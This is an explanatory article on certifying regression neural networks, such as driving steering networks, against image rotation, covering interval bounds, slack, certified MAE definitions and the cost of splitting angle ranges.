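# Certified robustness of regression networks under input transformations

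## What does it mean to certify a regression network under rotation?

A regression network is a neural network that outputs one or more continuous values instead of a class label. Certifying such a network under rotation means proving that its output stays within a stated range when the input image is rotated by any angle between set limits, including angles that were never tested.

The usual example is a steering network, which turns a picture of the road from a car's camera into one number, the steering angle. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, tested three such networks from a public competition run by Udacity, using rotated pictures, among others, to imitate changes in the camera's perspective. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, trained steering networks on Udacity's driving data, with colour images 66 pixels high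 and 200 wide, and computed guaranteed bounds on the steering angle for rotations of up to 2° either way. To their knowledge, nobody had verified a driving network under realistic geometric transformations before.

### Exact range and certified range

Yang and colleagues write the transformed image as P(x, θ), where x is the original image and θ is the parameter, here the rotation angle. The network f maps the transformed image to a number, the steering output f(P(x, θ)). For a fixed image, this output depends only on θ, which ranges from −2° to 2°. If m and M are the smallest and largest outputs over these angles, then [m, M] is the exact range, meaning the smallest interval that contains every output.

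Nobody has a practical way to compute the exact range of a large network directly. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and want to verify networks that detect runways during landing, call even the exact set of rotated images intractable, because rotation changes pixel values in a highly nonlinear way. The network adds nonlinearity of its own. Verification methods therefore compute something simpler and larger, a certified range [l, u] with a proof that

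l ≤ m ≤ M ≤ u.

Yang and colleagues state the regression problem in this form on their conference poster. The two ends, l and u, are the certified bounds. A method is sound if its certified range includes every reachable output. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. If a steering output can only lie between −90° and 90°, a method that always returns that whole interval is sound but uninformative. Better methods have less slack, which is the part of the certified range's width that comes from the proof method and not from real changes in the output. Slack equals (u − l) − (M − m).

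A guarantee of this kind is deterministic, meaning that it holds with certainty for every angle in the set. Randomized smoothing, which replaces a network by its average or median output under random noise, gives a probabilistic guarantee. For example, *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) certifies the averaged network using sampled estimates that are correct with high probability.

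### A worked example

Suppose that for one road image the steering output, in degrees, depends on the rotation angle as

g(θ) = 3 + 0.5θ + 10 · max(0, 0.2 − |θ − 0.7|).

The first two terms describe a gentle drift. The last term is a narrow spike between 0.5° and 0.9°. A network can easily produce such a spike because most image networks apply max(0, ·), called a ReLU, at every layer. The exact output range is [2°, 5.35°], with the minimum at θ = −2° and the maximum at the spike's peak, θ = 0.7°.

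A tester who tries every half degree runs the network nine times. None of the nine angles falls inside the spike, so the outputs, which range from 2° to 4°, give no indication of the missing 1.35°.

Interval arithmetic, a simple proof method, bounds each term separately over the whole set of angles. Over [−2°, 2°], the term 0.5θ lies between −1 and 1 and the spike term lies between 0 and 2, so the sum lies in [2, 6]. This range is sound, but its upper end is 0.65° too high because the calculation uses θ = 2° in one term and θ = 0.7° in the other. Splitting the range of angles into pieces, bounding each piece and taking the union removes most of this excess.

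| Spacing of the angles | Range from testing | Certified range | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4° (2 tests, 1 piece) | [2, 4] | [2, 6] | 0.65 |
| 0.5° (9 tests, 8 pieces) | [2, 4] | [2, 5.5] | 0.15 |
| 0.25° (17 tests, 16 pieces) | [2, 4.875] | [2, 5.375] | 0.025 |

Testing gives an inner estimate, which can only grow towards the exact output range as the tester adds angles. Certification gives an outer estimate, which shrinks towards that range as the method improves. A single test output beyond a safe limit proves that the network fails, while a certified range inside the limit proves that it does not. If the limit falls between the two estimates, neither estimate is enough to tell whether the network fails.

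Testing a regression network on a finer grid of angles does not generally certify its output at the angles in between. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, point out that even if an image classifier is tested at a million angles between 0° and 90°, an attack that fails at 30° and at 30.00009° may still succeed somewhere between them. The exception is when the rotation software rounds every moved pixel to the nearest whole position, because many neighbouring angles then give the same image and there are only finitely many images to test. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, count at most 95,496 distinct cases for rotations of up to 2° either way on a 299 × 299 image, and running the network on all of them gives the exact range of its output.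 Yang and colleagues blend neighbouring pixels instead of rounding, so in their setting the image changes continuously with the angle and the cases cannot all be tested.

Real networks do have peaks in their error that a tester can miss. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) studied image classifiers under rotations of up to 30° combined with small shifts. The error, plotted against angle and shift, had many separate local peaks, and a search that climbed from a random starting point often stopped at a low one. Trying a fixed grid of 31 angles and 25 shifts did far more damage, cutting a standard classifier's accuracy on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, from 93% to 3%. Even this is only an inner estimate of the damage, because the grid can miss worse cases between its points.

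For steering, the closest evidence concerns visibility, not rotation. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) blended clear and degraded images from a driving simulator, with a strength s running from 0 (clear) to 1 (full fog, for example), and measured the average steering drift along a road. A network trained only on clear images stayed within tolerance at full strength, with a drift of 0.69 times the tolerance in fog and 0.37 times in low sun. Its drift was largest at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the tolerance in fog at s = 0.41 and 1.87 times in low sun at s = 0.60. The fog peak barely exceeds the limit, but the low-sun peak is about five times what a check at full strength would have found. The simulated car left its lane on every lap in both conditions, but the intermediate peaks alone cannot explain this, because the laps ran at full strength.

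### Why slack matters more than in classification

Most research on certification concerns classifiers, which are easier to certify than regression networks. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. To certify it, a verifier needs a lower bound on the correct class's score that exceeds the upper bound on every other score. These bounds can be loose. If the correct class provably scores at least 4 and every other class at most 3, the classifier is certified, even if the true limits are 5.5 and 1. Looseness matters only when it makes the bounds overlap. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* that the network may then still be robust, but the verifier cannot decide.

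Regression tasks "do not have a strict notion of correctness", as Yang and colleagues put it. The result of certification is a range of outputs, rather than a guarantee that one score stays highest, so any slack in the bounds widens the result. A user who sees only a certified range 20° wide cannot tell whether the network's steering angle swings by 20° or hardly changes.

Setting a tolerance makes certification a yes-or-no question again. Pei and colleagues define a regression network as locally t-safe for an image x if |f(P(x, θ)) − f(x)| ≤ t for every allowed θ, where the user chooses t. In the worked example, the output for the unrotated image is 3°, so with t = 2.5° the output must stay between 0.5° and 5.5°. The exact range is within these limits. The certified range from a single piece, [2, 6], still fails the check, while the one from sixteen pieces, [2, 5.375], passes. Slack in the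 certified range again matters only when the exact range comes close to a limit.

Choosing the threshold takes outside knowledge. Tian and colleagues observe that a road image usually has no single correct steering angle, because a car can safely tolerate small variations. They set their tolerance by multiplying the network's ordinary error on unmodified images by an adjustable factor. A factor that is too small produces false alarms, and one that is too large hides real faults. Ghalan and colleagues derived their threshold from the geometry of the road. Their simulated car travelled at 20 miles per hour with 0.668 metres to spare on each side. They used data from earlier laps to fit how long the car held a steering error, which came to 1.85 seconds. A sustained error of about 0.84° would use up the spare room. At a higher speed or in a narrower lane, the same certified range could fail.

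It also matters where the tolerance is centred. Pei and colleagues centre it on the network's own output for the unrotated image. Zhang and Frank do the same, and point out that this value is always available when the network is in use. The true steering angle is known only for labelled data. Yang and colleagues have labels, so they judge their certified ranges by width and by distance from the true angle, which they measure with certified MAE.

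### Why a rotation is not pixel noise

Much of the theory of certification was developed for a different set of inputs, the pixel-noise ball. In its most common form, each pixel value may change independently by up to a small amount ε. A steering image in Yang and colleagues' experiment has 3 × 66 × 200 = 39,600 values, so noise has 39,600 degrees of freedom. Rotation has only one, because the original image and the angle determine every pixel of the new image. The rotated images therefore form a single curve through a space of 39,600 dimensions.

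Yet that curve covers a large distance in pixel space. A rotation of 2° moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by about 3.5 pixels. If the point lies on the edge of a white lane marking, its pixel can change from nearly black to nearly white. A noise ball wide enough to contain the rotated image would therefore have to let every pixel take almost any value, and no useful bound could hold for all the images in it. A ball that large also contains images that no camera can form, as Ghalan and colleagues say of night-time images. A certificate for a small noise ball is no substitute for one that covers rotation. Engstrom and colleagues found that resistance to pixel noise did not make image classifiers resistant to rotations and shifts.

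The set has only one parameter, but it is hard to handle because the curve bends and has no simple formula of the kind that verifiers accept. Yang and colleagues enclose a short stretch of the curve in a box, with a lower and an upper value for each pixel. The box contains every rotated image on that stretch, but it also contains images in which neighbouring pixels change in ways that no single angle could cause, so the enclosure is loose even before the network processes it.

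### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate bounds how far the output can move but does not measure accuracy. A network that outputs 0° for every image has an exact range of zero width, which any reasonable method will certify without slack, but it cannot steer a car around a bend. Similarly, the certified range [2, 6] is valid whether the correct steering angle is 4° or 15°.

A narrow output range is also desirable only if the correct output does not change under the transformation. That is a fair assumption for steering at 2°. Tian and colleagues doubt it at 30°, where the correct steering angle may depend on what the rotated image shows. For a network that locates points in an image, the assumption fails at any angle because the correct locations rotate with the image.

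A certificate for rotations of up to 2° in either direction guarantees nothing about a 2.1° rotation, or about a 1° rotation in fog. It also covers only rotations of a flat image in its own plane. A camera moving through a three-dimensional scene changes the picture in other ways, and *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) notes that earlier methods for bounding pixel values handle only two-dimensional transformations.

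Each certificate also applies to only one image. Pei and colleagues call this local safety, as opposed to global safety, which would cover every possible input and is much harder to establish. An average certified range over a thousand test images summarizes a thousand separate proofs. A new camera image has no proof until someone runs the verifier on it.

Finally, the proof usually concerns a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the network in the car rounds its results. In double-precision arithmetic, rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such differences to build classifiers that behave well in theory but badly on particular hardware or software. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the behaviour of the deployed version. They designed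 those networks to mislead, so the size of the discrepancy in an ordinary steering network remains an open question.

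## How are certified bounds compared?

Papers report several averages over a set of test images because no single number measures all of how accurate a regression network is, how far rotation can move its output, and how much the proof overestimates that movement. In the formulas below, xᵢ is the i-th of n test images, yᵢ is its label (such as the true steering angle), [lᵢ, uᵢ] is its certified range, and Σ means a sum over all n images.

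### Errors, widths and times

Standard MAE, the ordinary mean absolute error, uses the images as they are:

standard MAE = (1/n) Σ |f(xᵢ) − yᵢ|.

It measures accuracy and contains no information about rotation. Empirical MAE uses the largest error that testing finds for each image:

empirical MAE = (1/n) Σ max |f(P(xᵢ, θ)) − yᵢ|,

where the maximum runs over the angles θ that a tester, or an attack algorithm searching for bad angles, actually tried. A weak search produces a low empirical MAE, and the network then seems more robust than it is.

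Certified MAE also covers the angles that nobody tried, because it uses the certified bounds in place of tested outputs. Suppose it averages the worst error that each image's certified range allows. Then

standard MAE ≤ empirical MAE ≤ exact worst-case MAE ≤ certified MAE,

as long as the tester includes the unrotated image. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, a verifier that bounds small groups of neurons together, give all three computable numbers for a steering network under pixel noise, not rotation. With changes of up to 1/255 per pixel value, the standard MAE was 7.37°, an attack raised it to 9.41°, and the verifier gave a certified MAE of 10.17°. The exact worst-case average therefore lies in a gap of less than 0.8°.

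Certified width needs no labels:

certified width = (1/n) Σ (uᵢ − lᵢ).

The average certified width does not measure accuracy. The constant network described earlier gets a perfect score of zero, and halving every output of any other network halves its certified width without making it any safer. Very different cases can also have the same average. An average of 5.4° could mean that every image has a range about 5.4° wide, or that 97% of the images have ranges of zero width and the other 3% have ranges of 180°.

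One can judge how much of an image's certified width is slack by dividing that width by the tested width, which is the difference between the largest and smallest outputs found in testing. For a sound method this ratio is at least 1, and a ratio close to 1 proves that there is little slack. A high ratio is ambiguous, because either the proof is loose or the tests missed part of the true range. In the worked example with the narrow spike, eight pieces gave a certified width of 3.5° and nine tests gave a tested width of 2°, so the ratio is 1.75. The exact width is 3.35°, so the certified range is only 4% too wide, and the ratio is high almost entirely because the tests missed the spike.

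*Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (Hsiang, George and Anandkumar, 2026) plots the certified width at each position of a differential equation's solution beside the width that random sampling finds. Random samples rarely hit the worst case when thousands of input values can vary independently. For a single rotation angle, a tester can check a fine grid of values, so the ratio of certified to tested width is usually more informative than it is for pixel noise. The ratio is still uninformative for a nearly constant network, because the tested width is close to zero.

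Time per image is the total certification time divided by n. It depends on the hardware and on how many images share the work. The steering verifier of Yang and colleagues took 0.11 seconds per image on a machine with one Nvidia A100 graphics processor. Its weights for blending neighbouring pixels depend only on the angles and the image size, so the program computes them once and reuses them for a whole batch of images. The average time per image over a large test set can therefore be lower than the time to certify one image alone. Time per image also excludes training time.

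### Two definitions of certified MAE

Yang and colleagues define certified MAE as the larger of two averages, one for each end of the range:

larger-average MAE = max( (1/n) Σ |lᵢ − yᵢ| , (1/n) Σ |uᵢ − yᵢ| ).

The alternative is to find the worse end for each image separately and average afterwards:

per-image MAE = (1/n) Σ max( |lᵢ − yᵢ| , |uᵢ − yᵢ| ).

For example, two images might both have a true value of 0, with certified ranges [−1, 9] and [−9, 1]. The lower bounds are off by 1 and 9, and the upper bounds by 9 and 1. Both pairs average 5, so the larger-average MAE is 5. The per-image MAE is 9, because each image can have an error as large as 9.

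The larger average corresponds to every output moving to the same end of its range, but each image can have its own worst angle. The network might output 9 for the first image and −9 for the second even without rotation. Both values lie inside the certified ranges, and the standard MAE is 9. The larger-average MAE is still 5, which is less than the network's error on unmodified images. Despite its name, it is therefore not an upper bound on the worst-case error.

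The larger-average MAE understates the per-image MAE by at most a factor of two, because the larger of two errors is never more than their sum. The two are equal when the same end of the range has the larger error for every image.

Müller and colleagues call their measure the "certified maximum absolute steering angle error", which suggests the per-image definition, and their numbers are consistent with it. The largest possible error within a range is the distance from its midpoint to the label plus half its width. Subtracting half the certified width from the per-image MAE therefore gives the average distance between midpoints and labels. This should be close to the standard MAE if the ranges are roughly centred on the network's predictions. For PRIMA, the certified width is 5.30°, so the average distance is 10.17° − 2.65° = 7.52°, close to the standard MAE of 7.37°.

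By the same check, the certified MAE that Yang and colleagues report is probably a per-image average, although they define it as a larger-average MAE. Their network with certified training has a standard MAE of 5.36°, a certified width of 5.43° and a certified MAE of 8.05°. Subtracting half the width from the certified MAE gives 8.05 − 2.72 = 5.33°, almost exactly the standard MAE, as the per-image definition would predict. By contrast, if a network were 5.36° too far left on half the images and 5.36° too far right on the other half, with every range 5.43° wide and centred on the prediction, its larger-average MAE would be only 5.36°. To get near 8.05°, almost all of the network's errors would have to be on the same side. The arithmetic does not prove that the published number is a per-image average, but if it is, it does bound the worst-case error.

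### Saturated bounds

Steering outputs often have fixed limits, such as −90° and 90°. If every certified range fills these limits and every label lies inside them, the lower bound is off by 90 + yᵢ and the upper bound by 90 − yᵢ. With ȳ for the average label, the two averages are 90 + ȳ and 90 − ȳ, so

larger-average MAE = 90° + |ȳ|.

The formula no longer contains the network f, so the certified MAE depends only on the choice of test images and is the same for an excellent network as for an untrained one. The per-image MAE saturates in the same way, at 90° plus the average of |yᵢ|.

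For a steering network with ordinary training, Yang and colleagues report a certified width of 180° and a certified MAE of 97.56°. The certified MAE exceeds half the width by 7.56°, and this excess comes from the labels, not the network. If the certified MAE is a per-image average, the excess is the average magnitude of a label. A network that outputs 0° for every image would then have a standard MAE of 7.56°, a certified MAE of 7.56° and a certified width of zero. Both certified measures would be better than those of the network with certified training, which has a certified MAE of 8.05° and a certified width of 5.43°. Only the standard MAE would be worse, at 7.56° against 5.36°. Certified measures therefore mean little unless they are reported with the standard MAE, preferably alongside the score of a constant network as a baseline.

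Clipping a range to the output limits is sound if the network's output cannot leave them, but it can hide improvements in the bounds. Bounds of ±10,000° and ±100° both become ±90° after clipping, so a hundredfold tightening may not appear in the results. Reporting the bounds before clipping would show the difference, and reporting the share of images whose range fills the limits would show how much of an average comes from such images.

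### Measures that start from a tolerance

All the measures so far concern how far the output can move over a fixed set of inputs. Zhang and Frank instead fix a tolerance ε for the output and look for the largest set of inputs on which the output provably stays within it. Their main test network predicts the rotation angle of a handwritten digit, so rotation is the label here. The perturbation is pixel noise.

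The certified radius at tolerance ε is the largest R for which the method can guarantee that

|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ R.

Here g is the smoothed network, δ is the change to the pixels, and ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With a tolerance of 10°, their best method reached an average radius of 0.210, compared with 0.120 for an earlier method called α-smoothing. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.21 allows a change of 0.21 in one pixel, or 0.0075 in all 784 pixels at once.

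The radius measures distance from the network's own prediction, so it does not measure accuracy. Zhang and Frank add three measures that use the labels. They count a prediction as correct if it is within 10° of the label.

- Absolute accuracy at radius R is the share of all test images that are correct and have a certified radius of at least R.
- Conditional accuracy at radius R is the share of correct predictions among the images whose certified radius is at least R.
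- Certified MAE at radius R is the average ordinary error of those same images, measured around the circle, so that 359° and 1° are 2° apart.

This gives "certified MAE" a third meaning. It is the mean error on clean images, averaged over only the certified ones, and its formula contains no certified bound. Under an allowed perturbation, a certified image's error could be up to 10° higher.

Fewer images are certified as R grows, so this certified MAE can improve while the guarantees become rarer. For the best method, it fell from 4.36° at R = 0.05 to 1.94° at R = 0.25, while absolute accuracy fell from 95% to 5%. The test set had 100 images, so the 1.94° is an average over five. For a variant of the method that does not use the network's gradient, the value at R = 0.25 is the error on a single image. Conditional accuracy can also look good when few images are certified. It was at least 98%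 for every method at every radius, even where a method certified almost nothing. Absolute accuracy is the hardest of the three to inflate because every image without a certificate lowers it.

Comparisons can also mislead because Zhang and Frank choose the noise level separately for each method and measure. For example, α-smoothing has an absolute accuracy of 0% at R = 0.25 but a conditional accuracy of 100%. This is possible because the two values come from different noise levels, and so from different smoothed networks.

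They also compare each certified radius with the smallest perturbation that an attack needs to push the output past the tolerance. At one noise level, the attack's radius averaged 3.41 times the certified one. This average excludes 18 of the 100 images, for which the attack found no such perturbation within its search limit of 5.0. Certified radii at this noise level averaged about 0.16, so the ratios for the excluded images are probably above 20, and including them would roughly double the average. In two cases the ratio was below 1, meaning that the attack succeeded inside the certified radius. A guarantee that holds only with high probability allows for a few such failures, but even one would prove an error in a deterministic method or its code.

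### Why a radius and a width do not compare

A certified radius of 0.2 at a tolerance of 10° implies an output range at most 20° wide for noise up to 0.2. It gives no width for larger noise or for rotation. Radius and width can also rank the same two networks differently, so they differ in more than units.

For rotation, the natural counterpart of the radius is the largest angle up to which the output stays within the tolerance. This measure can rank networks differently from width, as with the spiky network from the worked example and a second network whose output is 3 + θ. Over rotations of up to 2° either way, the spiky network's exact output range is 3.35° wide and the second network's is 4° wide, so the spiky network is better by width. With a tolerance of 1°, the second network is better by radius because its output stays within the tolerance up to an angle of 1°, while the spiky network's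 output exceeds it at 0.57°, partway up the spike.

The radius can also jump when the tolerance changes slightly. With a tolerance of 2.3°, the spiky network fails at an angle of 0.70°, just before the peak of the spike. With a tolerance of 2.5°, the whole spike is within the tolerance, and the radius grows to 5° if the same formula holds for larger angles. The width over ±2° is 3.35° in both cases. Comparing a result given as a radius with one given as a width requires the certified deviation at many angles or noise levels, from which both can be calculated.

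### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Certified bounds are comparable only if both methods cover the same set of inputs. For rotation, this means the same range of angles, the same rule for blending pixels, and the same treatment of the corners, where rotation brings in areas outside the original picture. Yang and colleagues fill the corners with zeros by default, but their verifier can also repeat the border pixels, which produces different images. If the inputs don't match, one certificate may be narrower only because it covers less. For example, Hsiang and colleagues construct a disturbance that is zero at all eight points of a grid but not between them. A verifier that checks only the grid points reports a width of zero, although the disturbance shifts the true output by 0.1 everywhere.

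The number of pieces matters just as much. Yang and colleagues cut the 4° of steering rotations into 4,000 pieces of 0.001° per image. A method that uses 40 pieces may give wider ranges even if its verifier is more precise. Comparing methods at equal numbers of pieces favours a slow, precise verifier, while comparing them at equal computing time favours a fast one that can process more pieces, so a plot of width against time is more informative than either. The hardware should match as well. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that their slower, CPU-based solver distorted a comparison with a competing method that ran entirely on a graphics processor.

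The choice of test images can reverse the ranking of two verifiers. In one experiment with image classifiers, Yang and colleagues certified 42.3% of 10,000 test images under small combined changes in scale, rotation, contrast and brightness. DeepG, an earlier and much slower verifier, certified 43% of a subset of 100 images on a differently trained network. On the same 100 images, Yang and colleagues' method certified 49%.

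Output units and limits need to match too. Widths in degrees and in radians differ by a factor of 57, and a network that clips its output can never have a certified width wider than the range between its limits. Two widths in the same units may still not be comparable. PRIMA's certified width of 5.30° and the 5.43° of Yang and colleagues both come from Udacity driving data, the same basic network design and images of 66 × 200 pixels. But they are close only by coincidence, because one is for pixel noise and the other for rotation, and the networks were trained differently.

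Verifiers should be compared on the same network, and training methods should be compared with the same verifier. Müller and colleagues run PRIMA and a faster verifier on one steering network. Yang and colleagues use one verifier to compare three training methods for steering, but their comparison with DeepG changes both the verifier and the training method. Even with a fixed verifier, a smaller certified width may come from tighter bounds on that particular network rather than a steadier output. Output ranges found by testing would help to distinguish the two, but Yang and colleagues report only standard and certified results for steering.

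## How is a range of rotation angles turned into bounds on pixels?

Before a verifier can bound a network's output, it has to enclose all the rotated images. When image software rotates an image by a single angle, it computes each new pixel by finding the point of the original image that lands there, then calculating that point's brightness from the pixels around it. To cover a range of angles, a verifier can do the same two steps with intervals instead of single numbers. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) took this approach with image classifiers in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. To their knowledge, nobody had previously proved robustness to rotations that blend neighbouring pixels. The Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV), which Yang and colleagues used for their steering networks, applies the same idea on a graphics processor.

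### Rotating one pixel

Let u be a pixel's distance to the right of the image centre and v its distance above it. After a rotation by θ, the pixel at (u, v) takes its brightness from the point (u′, v′) of the original image, where

u′ = u cos θ + v sin θ

v′ = v cos θ − u sin θ.

This is the inverse rotation. Software works backwards from the new image because rotating the original pixels forwards would leave gaps between them.

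The point (u′, v′) usually lies between four pixels. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of them:

x′(u, v) = Σ x(m, n) · max(0, 1 − |u′ − m|) · max(0, 1 − |v′ − n|).

Here x(m, n) is the brightness of the original pixel in column m and row n, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sum runs over all pixels. A pixel one or more places away from the point horizontally or vertically has zero weight. Inside the image, the weights add up to 1.

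When an image is rotated by 0.5°, the pixel at (30, 10) takes its brightness from the point (30.086, 9.738), which lies between columns 30 and 31 and rows 9 and 10. If the edge of a lane marking runs between the two rows, with brightnesses of 0.9 and 0.8 in row 10 and 0.2 and 0.1 in row 9, the weighted average of the four is 0.708. At 1° the source point is (30.170, 9.475), and the average is 0.515. The brightness falls steadily between these two angles, so its true range over [0.5°, 1°] is [0.515, 0.708].

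Other transformations need only a different formula for the source point. A shift subtracts a constant from each coordinate, and scaling divides both by the same factor. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* extends the method to a camera that moves in three dimensions in front of a flat scene. Each coordinate of the source point is then a fraction whose denominator must stay away from zero for the pixel value to change continuously.

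### The same calculation with intervals

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper value. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. The difference runs from the first's lower end minus the second's upper end to the first's upper end minus the second's lower end. If both intervals contain only positive numbers, their product runs from the product of the lower ends to the product of the upper ends. When a function both rises and falls over an interval, its values at the ends may not bound it. Over [−2°, 2°], the cosine is 0.9994 at both ends but reaches 1 at 0°, so its interval is [0.9994, 1].

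For the pixel at (30, 10) and the angles [0.5°, 1°], the calculation goes as follows.

| Quantity | Interval arithmetic | True range |
|---|---|---|
| cos θ | [0.99985, 0.99996] | the same |
| sin θ | [0.00873, 0.01745] | the same |
| u′ | [30.083, 30.173] | [30.086, 30.170] |
| v′ | [9.475, 9.738] | the same |
| Weight of column 30 | [0.827, 0.917] | [0.830, 0.914] |
| Weight of row 10 | [0.475, 0.738] | the same |
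| Weight of pixel (30, 10) | [0.393, 0.677] | [0.394, 0.674] |
| Final brightness | [0.430, 0.817] | [0.515, 0.708] |

The interval for u′ is slightly too wide because its upper end combines the largest cosine, at 0.5°, with the largest sine, at 1°. Most of the excess width in the pixel's interval comes from the final sum. The true weights of the four pixels add up to 1 at every angle, but the upper ends of their intervals add up to 1.38 and the lower ends to 0.67. The final interval is therefore twice as wide as the true range. A uniformly grey area with a brightness of 0.5, which rotation does not change, gets the interval [0.34, 0.69].

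Singh and colleagues reduce this excess with a second bound. A weighted average always lies between the darkest and brightest pixels in it, so they keep only the part of the interval within that range. In the grey area this leaves exactly 0.5. At the edge of the lane marking it does not help, because the four pixels range from 0.1 to 0.9. FGV's published algorithm does not apply this second bound. In a worked example, Yang and colleagues scale a 3 × 3 image by up to 2% either way and get [0.53, 0.57] for the top-left pixel, although the brightest pixel that contributes to it is 0.55.

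### Splitting the range of angles

Over a wide range of angles, interval arithmetic gives useless bounds. For a pixel 100 places to the right of the centre, in a white area, rotations of up to 2° either way move the source point up and down by about 3.5 pixels, so seven rows could each have a weight of 1 at some angle. Interval arithmetic adds up the maximum weights and gives an upper bound of about 8.5, where white is 1. Capping the bound at 1 is sound, but the interval still covers every value from black to white.

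Verifiers avoid this by splitting the range of angles, as in the earlier example with the narrow spike. This is called parameter splitting. For each of the K pieces Θ₁, …, Θ_K, they compute a box of pixel intervals and pass it through the network separately. The certified range is the smallest interval that contains

f(P(x, Θ₁)) ∪ f(P(x, Θ₂)) ∪ … ∪ f(P(x, Θ_K)),

where each term is the output interval for one piece. The result is sound because every allowed angle lies in some piece. It also means that a single bad piece can spoil the certificate. If 3,999 pieces give [3°, 4°] and one gives [−60°, 70°], the certified range is [−60°, 70°].

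With the 4,000 pieces of 0.001° that Yang and colleagues use for steering, the pixel intervals are 0.00077 wide on average and 0.0040 at most. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels of brightness, so the average interval covers about a fifth of one level and the widest covers about one level. Intervals this narrow can still lead to a certified range of 180°, because the bounds widen inside the network.

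Splitting makes the excess small in absolute terms but not relative to the true change. Over a single 0.001° piece near 0.5°, the pixel in the worked example gets an interval about 0.0008 wide, twice the true change in brightness of about 0.0004. The published maximum width of 0.0040 includes a similar excess. At the edge of a steering image, a 0.001° rotation moves the source point by at most about 0.0017 pixels vertically and 0.0006 pixels horizontally. Bilinear interpolation cannot change the brightness by more than 1 per pixel in either direction, so the true change is at most about 0.0023, and more than 40% of the published width must be excess.

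### What a box loses even with perfect pixel bounds

Suppose an image has two pixels, both with the value 0.5 + t, where t lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The network outputs 10 times their difference. The pixels are always equal, so the output is always 0.

The interval for each pixel, [0.4, 0.6], is exact. But the box also contains the image in which the first pixel is 0.6 and the second is 0.4, which no value of t produces. Subtracting one interval from the other gives [−0.2, 0.2], and the certified range is [−2, 2], although the true output is the same for every t.

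With K equal pieces, each pixel interval is 0.2/K wide and the certified range is [−2/K, 2/K]. The range's width is 4/K, so doubling the number of pieces halves it. Four pieces give a width of 1, and 4,000 give 0.001. The number of pieces needed depends on the network as well as the rotation. If the network multiplied the difference by 1,000 instead of 10, reaching the same width would take a hundred times as many pieces.

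Singh and colleagues describe a kind of splitting that takes less computation, which they call batching. They compute pixel intervals for many small pieces, join the small boxes into one larger box, and run the network analysis once on that box. For the pixel at the edge of the lane marking, 500 pieces of 0.001° would bring the joined interval to within about 0.0002 of the true range at each end. Batching tightens the bounds on each pixel but still treats the pixels as independent, so it does not help with the two-pixel network. The joined intervals there are again [0.4, 0.6], and the certified range is still [−2, 2].

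Mohapatra and colleagues give a more general reason why a verifier has to split the range of angles. They prove that if a verifier encloses the network between linear functions, a certificate from a single pass also covers every weighted average of the images in the set. They show two images of a 3 whose average looks like an 8. If a classifier correctly labels the average an 8, no single pass can certify both images as a 3. Similarly, in regression, a certified range from one pass over [−2°, 2°] must also include the steering output for the average of the images rotated by −2° and 2°, in which every lane marking can appear twice.

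### The cost of splitting

Each extra parameter multiplies the number of boxes. The table gives the number of pieces in several of Yang and colleagues' experiments, calculated from their piece sizes. The first four rows are for classifiers on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits.

| Transformation | Pieces per parameter | Boxes | Average pixel width | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
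| Digits: rotation ±30° | 240 | 240 | 0.010 | 0.00045 s |
| Digits: shift ±2 pixels, both directions | 80 × 80 | 6,400 | 0.022 | 0.0090 s |
| Digits: scale, rotation, contrast, brightness | 20 × 80 × 2 × 1 | 3,200 | 0.031 | 0.0048 s |
| Digits: shear, rotation, scale, contrast, brightness | 16 × 64 × 16 × 1 × 1 | 16,384 | 0.015 | 0.024 s |
| Steering: rotation ±2° | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.00077 | 0.11 s |

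For the digits, the time is nearly proportional to the number of boxes, at 1.4 to 1.9 microseconds per box. The experiments with four and five parameters are feasible only because they barely split contrast and brightness. Splitting each of the five parameters into 64 pieces would give about a billion boxes and take roughly 26 minutes per image.

The steering network takes about 28 millionths of a second per box. If a certificate also had to cover a second parameter, split into 4,000 pieces, there would be 16 million boxes, and one image would take over seven minutes at the same speed. A third such parameter would increase the time to about 20 days.

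Using more pieces does not always help in practice. Cohen and colleagues ran FGV on a CIFAR10 classifier trained with augmentation and to resist pixel noise, but without certified bounds. For rotations of up to 10° in either direction, they made the pieces up to a thousand times finer.

| Piece size | Pieces | Images certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002° | 10 thousand | 6% | 0.57 s |
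| 0.0002° | 100 thousand | 19% | 5.39 s |
| 0.00002° | 1 million | 23% | 44.4 s |
| 0.000002° | 10 million | 23% | 443 s |

Cohen and colleagues' own method, which uses linear pixel bounds, certified 65% of the images in 1.9 seconds, so at least 65% are robust and FGV missed most of them. In exact arithmetic, finer pieces would shrink each box towards a single image, and the share certified by FGV would approach the share that is robust. Making the pieces ten times finer brought no gain, which suggests that something other than piece size limited the result, possibly rounding, but the experiment does not identify the cause.

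### How FGV makes many pieces affordable

FGV can process thousands of pieces because it reuses its interpolation weights, which do not depend on what an image shows, for every image and colour channel. The first three of the algorithm's four steps run only once for each piece:

1. Apply the inverse rotation, with the angle as an interval, to all pixel positions at once.
2. Compute an interval for the weight of every source pixel in every output pixel.
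3. Discard the zero weights. For each remaining weight, store the row and column of its source pixel. For each output pixel, store how many weights belong to it.
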